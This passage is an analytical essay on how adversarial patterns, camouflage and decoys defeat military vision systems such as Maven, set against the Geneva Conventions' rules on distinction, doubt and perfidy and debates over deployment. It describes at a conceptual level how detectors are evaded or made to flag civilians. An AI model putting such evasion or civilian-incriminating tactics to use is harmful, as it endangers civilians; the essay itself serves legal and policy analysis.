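The system can also choose which images to send to a reviewer. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a person to look when models at different scales disagree, and the same rule could apply to different sensors. If the radar detects something moving and the camera's model detects only a box, a reviewer would see the image. An attacker might respond by putting out enough decoys to cause more disagreements than the reviewers can check.

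## What evasion does to the classification of people in conflict

When a system flags someone in an armed conflict, the reviewer's decision may lead to that person's death. The reviewer has to decide whether the law permits an attack, which a detector's output does not show. Detecting a person, recognising an individual, spotting a weapon or uniform, and judging whether an attack would be lawful are separate tasks. Evasion works differently against each, and a model that is good at one may be useless for another.

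### From a person in an image to a lawful target

Vision systems can attempt everything except the legal judgement, but their answers always leave something open.

| Task | What the system reports | How someone could defeat it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a person | A box around a human figure | Patterned clothing, a cardboard box | Who the person is and what they are doing |
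| Recognising an individual | A match with a face on file | Covering the face | Whether that person has surrendered or is wounded, or should never have been on file |
| Spotting a weapon or uniform | A box around a rifle, or a type of clothing | Concealing the rifle, changing clothes | Who is carrying the rifle, and why |

Weapons are hard to spot from the air because they cover so few pixels. With the simple camera described earlier, where f is 1,000, a rifle one metre long covers about three pixels at 300 metres. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, says in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that early models couldn't tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, as experienced analysts of drone video could. Sometimes the difference was only three pixels. Microsoft, one of the contractors, dropped finer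 labels and kept only people and vehicles. Manson says the models later improved, but a model that labels people only as "person" can't help anyone tell a soldier from a farmer.

An official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced vision models for Maven, told The Cipher Brief that targeting means distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. Sharper images would help only up to a point, because the difference is legal.

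### Distinction, doubt and precaution

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Members of the armed forces are combatants, except for medical personnel and chaplains. Under Article 51, civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A civilian who lays a mine in the morning is a lawful target while doing so and may be protected again by the afternoon, though states disagree about when participation ends.

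Several of these rules distinguish between people who could look the same in a photograph. Someone who parachutes from an aircraft in distress is protected on the way down, while a paratrooper is not. A civil defence worker may carry a light weapon for self-defence and still be protected. A soldier lying in a ditch is a lawful target if he is waiting in ambush, but not if he is unconscious. Anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender is "hors de combat", or out of combat, provided they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. To tell these cases apart, an observer often has to know what happened before the picture was taken or outside its frame.

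Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat them as one. Under Article 57, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. It also forbids attacks they expect to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. None of these rules gives a percentage. A detector's confidence of 0.7 in "person with rifle" is not a 70% probability that the law permits an attack, so an operator can't comply with the rule on doubt just by setting a confidence threshold.

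The Protocol also allows for fighters who look like civilians. Combatants must normally distinguish themselves from the population during an attack and while preparing for one. Where the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, Article 44 lets them keep their combatant status if they carry their arms openly during the engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for it. Until then, a camera image shows nothing that distinguishes a fighter in ordinary clothes with a hidden rifle from a civilian. Hiding the weapon is the simplest way to evade a weapon detector, and it takes no knowledge of machine learning.

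The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* reports that 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined. The basic duty of distinction still binds them as customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as binding. States agree less about the more detailed rules, including the rule on doubt.

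### Maven

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how the Pentagon's main targeting software works. Vision models search live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. Although the software does most of the searching, a person approves each strike. Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began in February 2026.

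Manson's reporting gives reason to doubt CSIS's claim that this can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) retells her account of an artillery targeter clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. According to GZERO Media, adding language models raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. In an earlier exercise that CSIS describes, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched one that had needed more than 2,000. If 20 people shared 5,000 targets over a 12-hour day, they would have just under three minutes for each. These figures come from different settings, and staffing in the Iran war may have been quite different, but three minutes is not long to find out whether a man with a shovel is burying a mine or a water pipe. In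 *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

Published accuracy figures are few and old. More than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts Maven's accuracy at about 60%. In tests at least two years old, human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified 84% of objects correctly, compared with about 60% for Maven, which did even worse in settings unlike the deserts that dominated its training data. These tests didn't measure how well the software told fighters from civilians, and a single percentage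 doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms. The Pentagon and Palantir, which supplies the software, declined to comment on its performance in Iran, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

A correct detection can contribute to the death of a civilian. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and tore off the arm of a third. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but people misjudged who was inside.

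Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there. The number of strikes the software aided is classified, so the rise may have had other causes.

The missile strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war shows how context can matter more than the picture. Livingstone reports at least 168 deaths. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between them, sometime between 2013 and 2016. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who say human analysts missed the change, although even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The sources say the site was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. The Pentagon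 had not published its findings by late November, so Maven's role remains unclear.

### Gaza and Ukraine

The *New York Times* reported in March 2024 that Israeli military intelligence ran a face-recognition programme in Gaza, and that soldiers at a checkpoint had detained the poet Mosab Abu Toha after the programme matched his face to a list of wanted people. The match led to his arrest and interrogation, not directly to an attack. An Israeli officer told the newspaper that the technology had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. Such examples are evidence that errors happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

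In Ukraine, a pilot often chooses a drone's target, and software then tracks it for the last part of the flight, when jamming may cut the radio link. Some of these drones can also find targets automatically. A Ukrainian drone maker told Livingstone that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is one company's estimate and doesn't separate people from vehicles, but it is evidence that ordinary concealment defeats vision systems in a real war.

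None of these accounts describes anyone using a computed adversarial example against Maven, the Israeli programme or a Ukrainian drone. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, wrote the most detailed legal study of the subject, *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), which treats such use in battle as a future development. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none exist, partly because armies keep successful tricks secret.

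Evasion by other means is well documented. Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024) describes how Russia muffled its low-flying drones after Ukraine developed acoustic sensors to locate them, and how Ukraine then adjusted its detection algorithms. Models also lose accuracy without any deception. The Modern War Institute (2026) warns that they are reliable only in surroundings like those they were trained on. Colijn and Podar's *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives the example of new uniforms making combatants harder to recognise.

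### When few of the people are fighters

An invented example shows how evasion affects the people who remain in view. A town has 10,000 inhabitants, of whom 100 are fighters. A classifier correctly labels 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians, which is far better than any published result for a real system. It flags 95 of the fighters and 495 of the 9,900 civilians, so only 16% of the 590 people it flags are fighters.

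Now half of the fighters whom the classifier would have detected learn to evade it. About 48 are still flagged, along with the same 495 civilians, and under 9% of the flags are right. In general, if a share π of the population are fighters, the classifier detects a share s of them and wrongly flags a share q of the civilians, and a share e of the detected fighters evade it, then the share of correct flags is

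π · s · (1 − e) / ( π · s · (1 − e) + (1 − π) · q )

Evasion has not put any more civilians in danger so far, but it will if the operators notice that they are missing fighters and loosen the threshold. Suppose the classifier now flags 10% of civilians, which is 990 people, double the earlier number. Even if it also flags every fighter who had evaded it, under 9% of the people flagged are fighters, the same share as before.

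How much this matters depends on where the system operates. The table keeps the 95% and varies the number of fighters.

| Fighters among 10,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Correct flags | Correct flags if half the detected fighters evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% | 51% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 90% |

Evasion hardly changes the probability that a flagged person is a fighter when half the people in view are fighters, as they might be near a front line. In a town, where few people are fighters, most flags are wrong even before anyone evades the system. A test on a military range, where most of the people in the pictures are soldiers, would therefore overstate how reliable the same model's flags are in a town.

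A human reviewer can remove many of the errors. Suppose the reviewer approves every flagged fighter and wrongly approves one flagged civilian in ten. In the original example, this leaves 95 fighters and about 50 civilians, so 66% of the approved flags are right. With the looser threshold, the reviewer approves 99 civilians if they are equally careful with nearly twice as many flags. A reviewer who accepts every flag would approve all 990 civilians.

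The example also makes the classifier's task look easier than it is by treating "fighter" as something visible, like "cat". In practice, the model would use a rifle, a type of clothing or a pattern of movement as a stand-in, and fighters can drop these signs more easily than civilians can avoid showing them by accident.

### Making civilians look like targets

An attacker can also try to cause false positives. In the Lieber Institute piece, Kwik imagines an occupied town where AI sentry guns shoot dozens of people on their way home from the market. All of them were carrying toy turtles that a vendor had given out that morning. The occupier's enemy had printed the turtles with a pattern that the guns' software classified as a rifle. This fictional scenario builds on the real turtle that Athalye and colleagues made.

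Kwik describes several reasons an army might cause such errors. It might want the enemy's weapons to fire on the enemy's own troops. It might want civilian deaths because they discredit the other side. Or it might only want the enemy to waste ammunition, and not care whether the drone hits a bus or a tree. It could also aim for errors of any kind, so that the enemy loses faith in the system and withdraws it. Kwik calls this "random drop" and notes that it is easier than causing a particular error.

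The experiments on targeted attacks support this. To pass a handbag off as a rifle, an attacker has to make the classifier produce one particular wrong label, and the untrained people who copied lines with a pen could rarely do that. In war, the attacker usually can't see the classifier's output either. Soldiers can tell that their pattern works if a sentry gun ignores them, but an army that gives handbags to civilians has to wait for the gun to fire to learn whether the bags work. The civilians also have to carry the bags in view of the camera.

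One reason not to rely on this difficulty is that the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks shrinks as the number of labels falls. If a system has only the labels "fighter" and "civilian", it labels any civilian it misclassifies as a fighter, so even random drop puts civilians in danger.

A single mistaken detection may be enough to cause a false alarm. Suppose a bag is mistaken for a rifle in 1% of images. If the system takes 100 independent images and reacts to a single detection, the chance of a false alarm is 63%, or less if the images resemble each other. Long observation therefore helps someone who wants to incriminate others, although it makes hiding harder. Requiring three detections would cut the chance of a false alarm from 63% to 8% but would let more fighters escape.

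An attacker may not need a computed pattern. Armies have long used dummy tanks and wooden guns as decoys. If a detector can't tell a weapon from a basket, someone could give out baskets as decoys.

### Ruses and perfidy

Deceiving the enemy is mostly legal. Article 37 of the Protocol permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to trust that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that trust. Pretending to surrender or to be a civilian in order to shoot soldiers who approach is perfidy. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-linked cyber-defence centre CCDCOE, cites a US military manual that reads the prohibition more narrowly and suggests that the law may not forbid using such deception to capture an enemy.

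A uniform that a detector misses is a form of camouflage. A pattern that makes the software label a soldier "civilian" or "Red Cross worker" is harder to classify. If the soldier then walks up to an autonomous tank and kills its crew's comrades nearby, Kwik thinks the soldier has not betrayed anyone's confidence, because in his view the rule against perfidy protects the trust of human beings, and a machine only executes its program. He considers perfidy more plausible if the label persuades a human operator to cancel a strike. He also mentions the opposing argument that the machine carries out its commander's will, so deceiving it deceives the commander.

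The purpose of the rule supports the opposing argument. The law prohibits perfidy because soldiers who have been tricked by attackers posing as civilians become less willing to spare real civilians. An army whose software had repeatedly mistaken attackers for civilians would have the same reason to distrust the "civilian" label, and might remove it or require a higher score before the software spares anyone. But soldiers may not know which label their pattern produces. Kwik points out that an army that only wants to avoid detection, and happens to be labelled "Red Cross", hardly has the intent perfidy requires.

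| Deception | Likely legal status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers wear a pattern that a detector misses | Lawful ruse | It works like camouflage |
| A pattern on an empty shed makes a drone report a tank | Lawful ruse if no civilians are at risk | It works like a decoy |
| Soldiers kill an enemy after a pattern makes software label them civilians | Disputed | Kwik doubts that anyone can betray a machine's confidence |
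| Software reports imaginary civilians around an arms depot | Disputed | Kwik doubts that this is human shielding, since it endangers no real civilians |
| Soldiers paint a red cross on an ammunition lorry | Prohibited | Article 38 forbids improper use of the emblem |
| An army gives civilians bags that software takes for rifles, so that it shoots them | Prohibited | It is an attack on civilians |

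### Who is responsible for the harm

If a pattern causes a drone to bomb a house, the drone's owner and the people who made the pattern could blame each other. Which side is responsible affects what each has to do beforehand, because the duties to verify a target and weigh the expected harm fall on whoever carries out the attack.

Kwik bases his answer on what the maker of the pattern intended and could foresee. In his view, someone who uses the enemy's weapon to kill civilians, or the enemy's own troops, is attacking them through that weapon. Someone who only wants the weapon to miss is also attacking if harm to others is foreseeable, for example because the street is crowded. This goes further than the Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by experts, which mostly leaves responsibility with the weapon's owner unless the other side intended the harm. The Lieber Institute's *When the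 Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* also finds it hard to call mere deflection an attack if nobody directs the weapon at a new target.

Kwik goes further because an owner often can't detect a pattern before it takes effect, so civilians would have no protection if only the owner had duties towards them. Owners could use this argument as an excuse to deploy fragile systems. Kwik tries to prevent that by keeping the owner's duty to test and monitor the system, and under the Protocol, violations by one side don't release the other from its obligations to civilians. Researchers have published attacks on image classifiers since 2013, so an army can't plausibly claim that an attempted attack was unforeseeable, even if it couldn't have foreseen the particular pattern.

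Proving intent would be difficult. Kwik suggests inferring it from technical evidence, since a backdoor that works at a chosen moment is unlikely to be an accident. The evidence would be much weaker for a patterned coat or bag. Usually only the weapon's owner would have the images and logs, and the owner has an interest in blaming someone else.

### Civilians in anti-surveillance clothing

People in a war zone could wear the shirts and knitwear sold to those who object to surveillance. Wearing such clothing does not make a civilian a lawful target, because hiding one's face or body from a camera is not in itself taking a direct part in hostilities. No account of Maven, Gaza or Ukraine cited here describes an attack on someone because of such clothing, but the clothing could increase the danger in several ways.

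The clothing might hide civilians from software that counts them before an attack. Planners have to estimate how many civilians an attack would harm, and Kwik discusses systems that hold back when they detect too many. Suppose 20 civilians are near a target, and ten of them wear a pattern that hides them in 80% of images. Software that counts people in one image would then report about 12, even if it detects everyone else. Clothing that protects civilians from a system used to find people therefore doesn't protect them when a system is used to check whether a street is empty.

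Fighters might wear the same pattern, and operators could then retrain the detector to recognise it and treat it as a sign of a fighter. Suppose half of the 100 fighters in the invented town wear the pattern and 1% of the 9,900 civilians do. Of the 149 wearers, 99 would be civilians, or about two out of three, even though a fighter is 50 times as likely as a civilian to wear it. The rule on doubt would require an attacker to treat a wearer as a civilian unless there was other evidence.

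The pattern might also produce a label that nobody intended. Designers test whether a detector still detects a person, usually on public models trained on everyday photographs, but not whether a military model detects a weapon instead. There is no evidence that any garment on sale has this effect, and it is unlikely for any particular model because targeted attacks are difficult.

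## Whether such systems should be deployed in conflict

Armies already use vision models to help find targets, so what they have to settle is how much to let the models determine. The argument against relying on them runs as follows:

1. People can make any current vision model err.
2. The people whom a system classifies can cause such errors cheaply.
3. Defences leave many of these errors in place.
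4. In a conflict, people have a strong motive to cause errors, and the errors can kill.
5. Armies should therefore not let such systems determine whom they attack.

The first four statements are about facts and the fifth is about what armies ought to do, so the argument also needs a standard for how much error is acceptable. Someone could accept all the facts and still favour using the systems because they think soldiers make worse mistakes. The conclusion is also narrower than a ban on vision models in war, since an army that accepted it could still use a model to sort old footage or wake a guard.

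### Whether laboratory results carry over

Nobody has published an attack on a military targeting system in use, so the word "any" goes beyond the evidence. Some of the published attacks may also be weaker than they look. Zhang and colleagues at RAND reproduced many of them but could not reproduce others, and they suspect some researchers had picked their best examples. An army could reasonably say that its models differ from those in these papers.

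Researchers have found attacks on every widely used type of image model, and the transfer attack of August 2026 still fooled recent commercial models about two-thirds of the time. An army has no good reason to assume its own model is an exception until it has tested it, as RAND advises the Pentagon to do.

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes vulnerability to adversarial examples as inherent in current methods, unlike ordinary software bugs, which programmers can correct. Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist, so it is too early to say that nobody will ever eliminate them. But a decision about deployment now can rest on the fact that nobody has done so yet.

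### Computed patterns and ordinary concealment

RAND concludes that, overall, attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, partly because ordinary concealment is often cheaper and works better.

Zhang and colleagues tested a program that identified speakers from clips of Mandarin speech with 82% accuracy. Faint computed noise reduced its accuracy to 70%, plain static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate, which listeners didn't notice, to 32%. The two crude methods did more damage and took far less knowledge, though the comparison favours them because the researchers had computed the noise to fool a different kind of program, one that transcribes speech.

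This is a good reason for a commander to worry less about computed patterns on enemy vehicles, but not to trust the detector. Simple concealment also defeats detectors, and the commander is no better off if a fighter escapes detection under a blanket rather than in a coat with an optimised pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether AI gives an army a new weakness. For radar they conclude that it does not, because the best tricks fool human analysts as well. A good camouflage net also fools both people and AI. But the Marines' cardboard box would have made a human guard suspicious, so an army that replaces the guard with the detector does acquire a new weakness.

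The verdict also has a limited scope. RAND filmed a vehicle from the air and studied only failures to detect it, leaving decoys for later work. Its estimate that a pattern might have to be the size of a football field does not apply to a sentry gun or a checkpoint camera, which films people from a few metres away, the range at which adversarial clothing has worked on volunteers. RAND also expects an army to discover a huge painted patch within days. Its owner can't easily repaint it, but a person wearing a pattern can change clothes daily.

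People with little expertise can therefore hide from a computer vision system, either by improvising or by using a pattern that a specialist has already made to work on the system's model. There is much less evidence that anyone can easily make a civilian look like a fighter.

### Safeguards around the model

An operator might tolerate a fragile model if the rest of the system makes up for it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most organisations should do this, because attacks on them are rare and a robust model makes more mistakes every day.

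They support this with a simple model of costs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. If all mistakes are equally bad, robustness pays only when

p · A > z

With an accuracy of 95% and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 points. Real robust models lose more than that, and they also do worse under attack than on ordinary inputs. If a robust model gets a share r of the attacked inputs right, and a mistake under attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the condition becomes

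k · p · r > (1 − p) · z

For the most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison, z is 12.2 points and r is 62.1%. If 1% of inputs are attacks, a mistake under attack would have to be more than 19 times as bad as an ordinary one to justify using this model. That can happen at a bank, where a thief may move the money to a country that won't return it. A ratio that high is harder to defend when the mistake kills a civilian, since the death is equally bad whether or not an attacker caused the mistake. A robust targeting model could therefore cause more deaths through ordinary errors than it prevents by resisting attacks, unless attacks are common.

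Raff and colleagues also cite the computation needed for training, which they estimate at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount. Other researchers estimate 3 to 30 times, which weakens this part of the case.

They then examine eight supposedly real-world attacks and find that simpler measures would have dealt with most of them. In one case, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check at a Chinese tax office and obtained $77 million. The proposed remedy is to register people in person and give them a cryptographic key, which makes the face check much less important.

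Measures like this work because the operator can decide who uses the system, but an army can't require everyone in view of a drone to register first. Raff and colleagues argue that most applications don't need robust models, but they make an exception for governments, whose opponents include other states with the means to try many attacks at once. They advise governments to catalogue the plausible attacks on each model, make the riskiest models more robust and change the procedures around them. Their argument therefore doesn't support trusting a fragile model in war.

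An army can use other safeguards, such as several kinds of sensor, but these can fail together. Zhang and colleagues describe an Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her movements each time, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. According to RAND, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too.

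Uber later changed the software to keep the record, and accident investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision. The fault was simple to fix once it was known. Nobody had tried to fool the car, but an opponent who wanted all three sensors to fail would have looked for a case like this.

### Misses and wrongful attacks

Most of the evidence for evasion concerns missed detections, which endanger civilians mainly when operators respond by loosening the detection threshold. A missed detection can also lead directly to deaths, for example when the system guards a camp.

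How bad each error is depends on what happens after a detection. Suppose an army considers killing a civilian w times as bad as letting a fighter go. Attacking everyone the system flags would then do more good than harm only if it flags more than w fighters for every civilian. The table applies this rule to the hypothetical population of 10,000 from the discussion of base rates.

| Fighters among 10,000 people | Fighters flagged for each civilian flagged | The same after half the detected fighters evade |
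|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 19 | 9.5 |

In the town with 100 fighters, attacking flagged people would make sense only to someone who thinks letting a fighter go is at least five times as bad as killing a civilian, or at least ten times as bad after the evasion. Where half the population are fighters, the same policy could make sense, even after the evasion, to someone who thinks killing a civilian is nine times as bad as letting a fighter go.

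The legal rule on doubt doesn't allow an army to settle the matter this way, but the calculation is still useful because it shows what values a given threshold implies. Few commanders would openly defend the values in the first row.

For a system that only wakes a guard, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because a miss can get the squad killed while a false alarm only disturbs some sleep. A detector that is far too unreliable to trigger a weapon may therefore be worth having as an extra alarm, provided the squad still posts a guard.

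### Human performance as the standard

The best argument for deployment is probably that if a machine made fewer targeting mistakes than soldiers do, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths. People make terrible targeting mistakes without AI, and they are easy to deceive. According to the Belfer Center, the Allies set out inflatable tanks opposite Calais before the D-Day landings in 1944, and German analysts took them for an invasion force.

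In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (2022), Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini argue that a person should remain in control of autonomous weapons as a "fail-safe". They accept that such weapons might one day make fewer mistakes on average than competent soldiers. But they want a person in control because the weapons could still make disastrous mistakes that no soldier would, such as taking a school bus for an ostrich because of a faint change to the picture. They also argue for caution while so much about these weaknesses is uncertain.

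A low average doesn't rule out rare disasters, but that reply is incomplete, because soldiers also make disastrous mistakes that a machine would not, out of fear, exhaustion or revenge. What matters more is that opponents adapt. Suppose a model errs on 2% of ordinary images and a person on 5%, and that a new disguise raises the figures to 80% and 10%. The two are equally good when the share p of images with the disguise satisfies

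2 · (1 − p) + 80 · p = 5 · (1 − p) + 10 · p

which gives a p of about 4%. Above that share the person makes fewer mistakes, although the model did better in the original test. Opponents who learn of the disguise will make it more common. They can also use it against every copy of the model, whereas a trick that fools one guard may not fool the next.

The number of strikes matters as well as the error rate. If a system halves the share of strikes that are mistaken but lets an army carry out five times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes rises by a factor of 2.5. Without the model's flag, there would often be no strike at all, so comparing the model only with a soldier who would also have fired makes it look better than it is.

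A fair test would compare people working with the software to people working without it, in the same place and against opponents who try to deceive both groups. The published figures for Maven, in which human analysts identified more objects correctly than the software did, do not come from a test like this.

Some people think that no such test could justify letting a machine decide to kill. In Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls this a moral line and says better technology can't fix the problem. Her objection doesn't depend on adversarial examples, which matter to people who would accept a machine that performed well enough.

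### How much to leave to people

Leaving the decision to a person helps only if that person can see the system's mistake. Amoroso and colleagues describe a test on software that labels pictures and explains its answers. After a slight change to a picture of a lorry, the label was still correct, but the explanation pointed to the cloudy sky. An attacker could use such changes to mislead an operator who trusts the explanations. The lorry was still plainly visible, so the operator would be safer looking at the picture than relying on the explanation.

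The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, doubts that people can serve as a safeguard when software shapes their choices. In a 2018 white paper, it advised militaries to avoid machine learning wherever an enemy can influence the input, until researchers understand the attacks better and can defend against them. It opposed using such software for target selection, fire control, and most command and intelligence work. It recommended using it for logistics, equipment maintenance and defensive cybersecurity instead, and called for open research on robustness.

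Amoroso and colleagues would let a person use a model's advice on whom to attack, while EFF opposes even that. EFF's position would rule out Maven as the US military now uses it. The white paper hardly discusses the targets an army would miss without such software. In RAND's scenario, people can examine only a small part of the incoming images, so they would overlook many real targets. Missing those targets is acceptable if the alternative is a long list of doubtful ones that nobody has time to check. It is harder to justify when the software is an alarm that only prompts a guard to look, and EFF's rule seems too broad in that case.

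The facts support the conclusion about attacks on people better than they support a general ban. A flag from a vision model can be a reason to look more closely, but it shouldn't decide whether someone is a lawful target. A reviewer who has three minutes and no other information is in practice letting the flag decide.

### Conditions for use

Those who would allow some military use have proposed conditions that reduce the damage evasion can do. The first is to limit what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Amoroso and colleagues note that few people object to the Israeli Iron Dome or the American Phalanx, which shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. No civilian object closely resembles a missile in flight.

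If a weapon is not allowed to select people as targets, nobody can trick it into shooting someone by making their shopping look like a rifle, but it might still mistake a bus for a tank. Limiting where it operates keeps it away from towns, where most of the objects it identified as targets would be misidentified. Limiting how long it operates gives opponents less opportunity to study its weaknesses and requires a commander to reassess the situation before renewing the mission.

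A second condition is to test the system against people who may try anything. The Marines' game is a good model because nobody told them which tricks to use. A convincing test also needs many attempts. If the system had caught all eight Marines, the true evasion rate could still have been as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 independent attempts to evade the system, all of them unsuccessful. Even then, the test would cover only the kinds of tricks the testers think of, so the testers should include people who know the place and have a reason to hide there.

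An army also needs records of what the system did. Amoroso and colleagues favour a "glass box", an idea from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an expert group. The weapon would automatically store information on each engagement that shows whether an operator was really in control, and an international body could request it if there was reason to suspect a violation. This would help investigate wrongful attacks. It would help less with misses, because a weapon that overlooks someone records no engagement. Finding misses requires spot checks of discarded images, much like the random audits that Raff and colleagues recommend for companies.

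The last condition is to withdraw the system when opponents have learned to evade it. Zhang and colleagues want staff to watch for patterns of failure so that an army notices evasion quickly. The Belfer Center would require government agencies to consider possible attacks before deploying a system and to have a response plan.

A rule requiring an army to withdraw a system after it fails would give opponents a reason to cause errors to discredit the system. The army can follow the rule only if it can work without the system for a while. If it has already dismissed the analysts who used to do the job, it will be tempted to keep using software it knows has failed.

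### US policy

The Pentagon's long-standing policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, meets some of these conditions on paper. Its 2023 version requires a review of whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Weapons must also be tested realistically against opponents who adapt, and must keep to the time and area the commander intended. The directive does not ban autonomous attacks on people. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, so these requirements may have changed.

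NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision foresees a move towards more autonomy, from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

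In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The plans emphasise rapid testing and fielding, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). A further memo sets near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Fast fielding could help counter evasion if weaknesses are also repaired quickly, but it could also leave testers acting as opponents less time to find those weaknesses before the systems are fielded.

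Monitoring appears to lag behind. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a system's performance, an army won't know to withdraw it when opponents learn to evade it.

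### The Red Cross position and the treaty talks

The Red Cross wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Amoroso and colleagues explain that its 2021 position would ban those that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and require a person who can intervene and switch the weapon off.

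Because of adversarial examples, the ban on unpredictable weapons could, if read strictly, cover any autonomous weapon that relies on a vision model and operates where an opponent can change the scene. Such a weapon may behave predictably in every test and stop doing so when someone puts an unfamiliar pattern in front of it. States would have to agree on how much resistance to deception a weapon needs to count as predictable.

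Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, without producing binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) blames the requirement for consensus, which lets a single country block a proposal. It names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main countries to have done so. In September 2026, 128 states agreed on an expert text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the result "significantly watered down", but also reports record support for negotiating binding rules.

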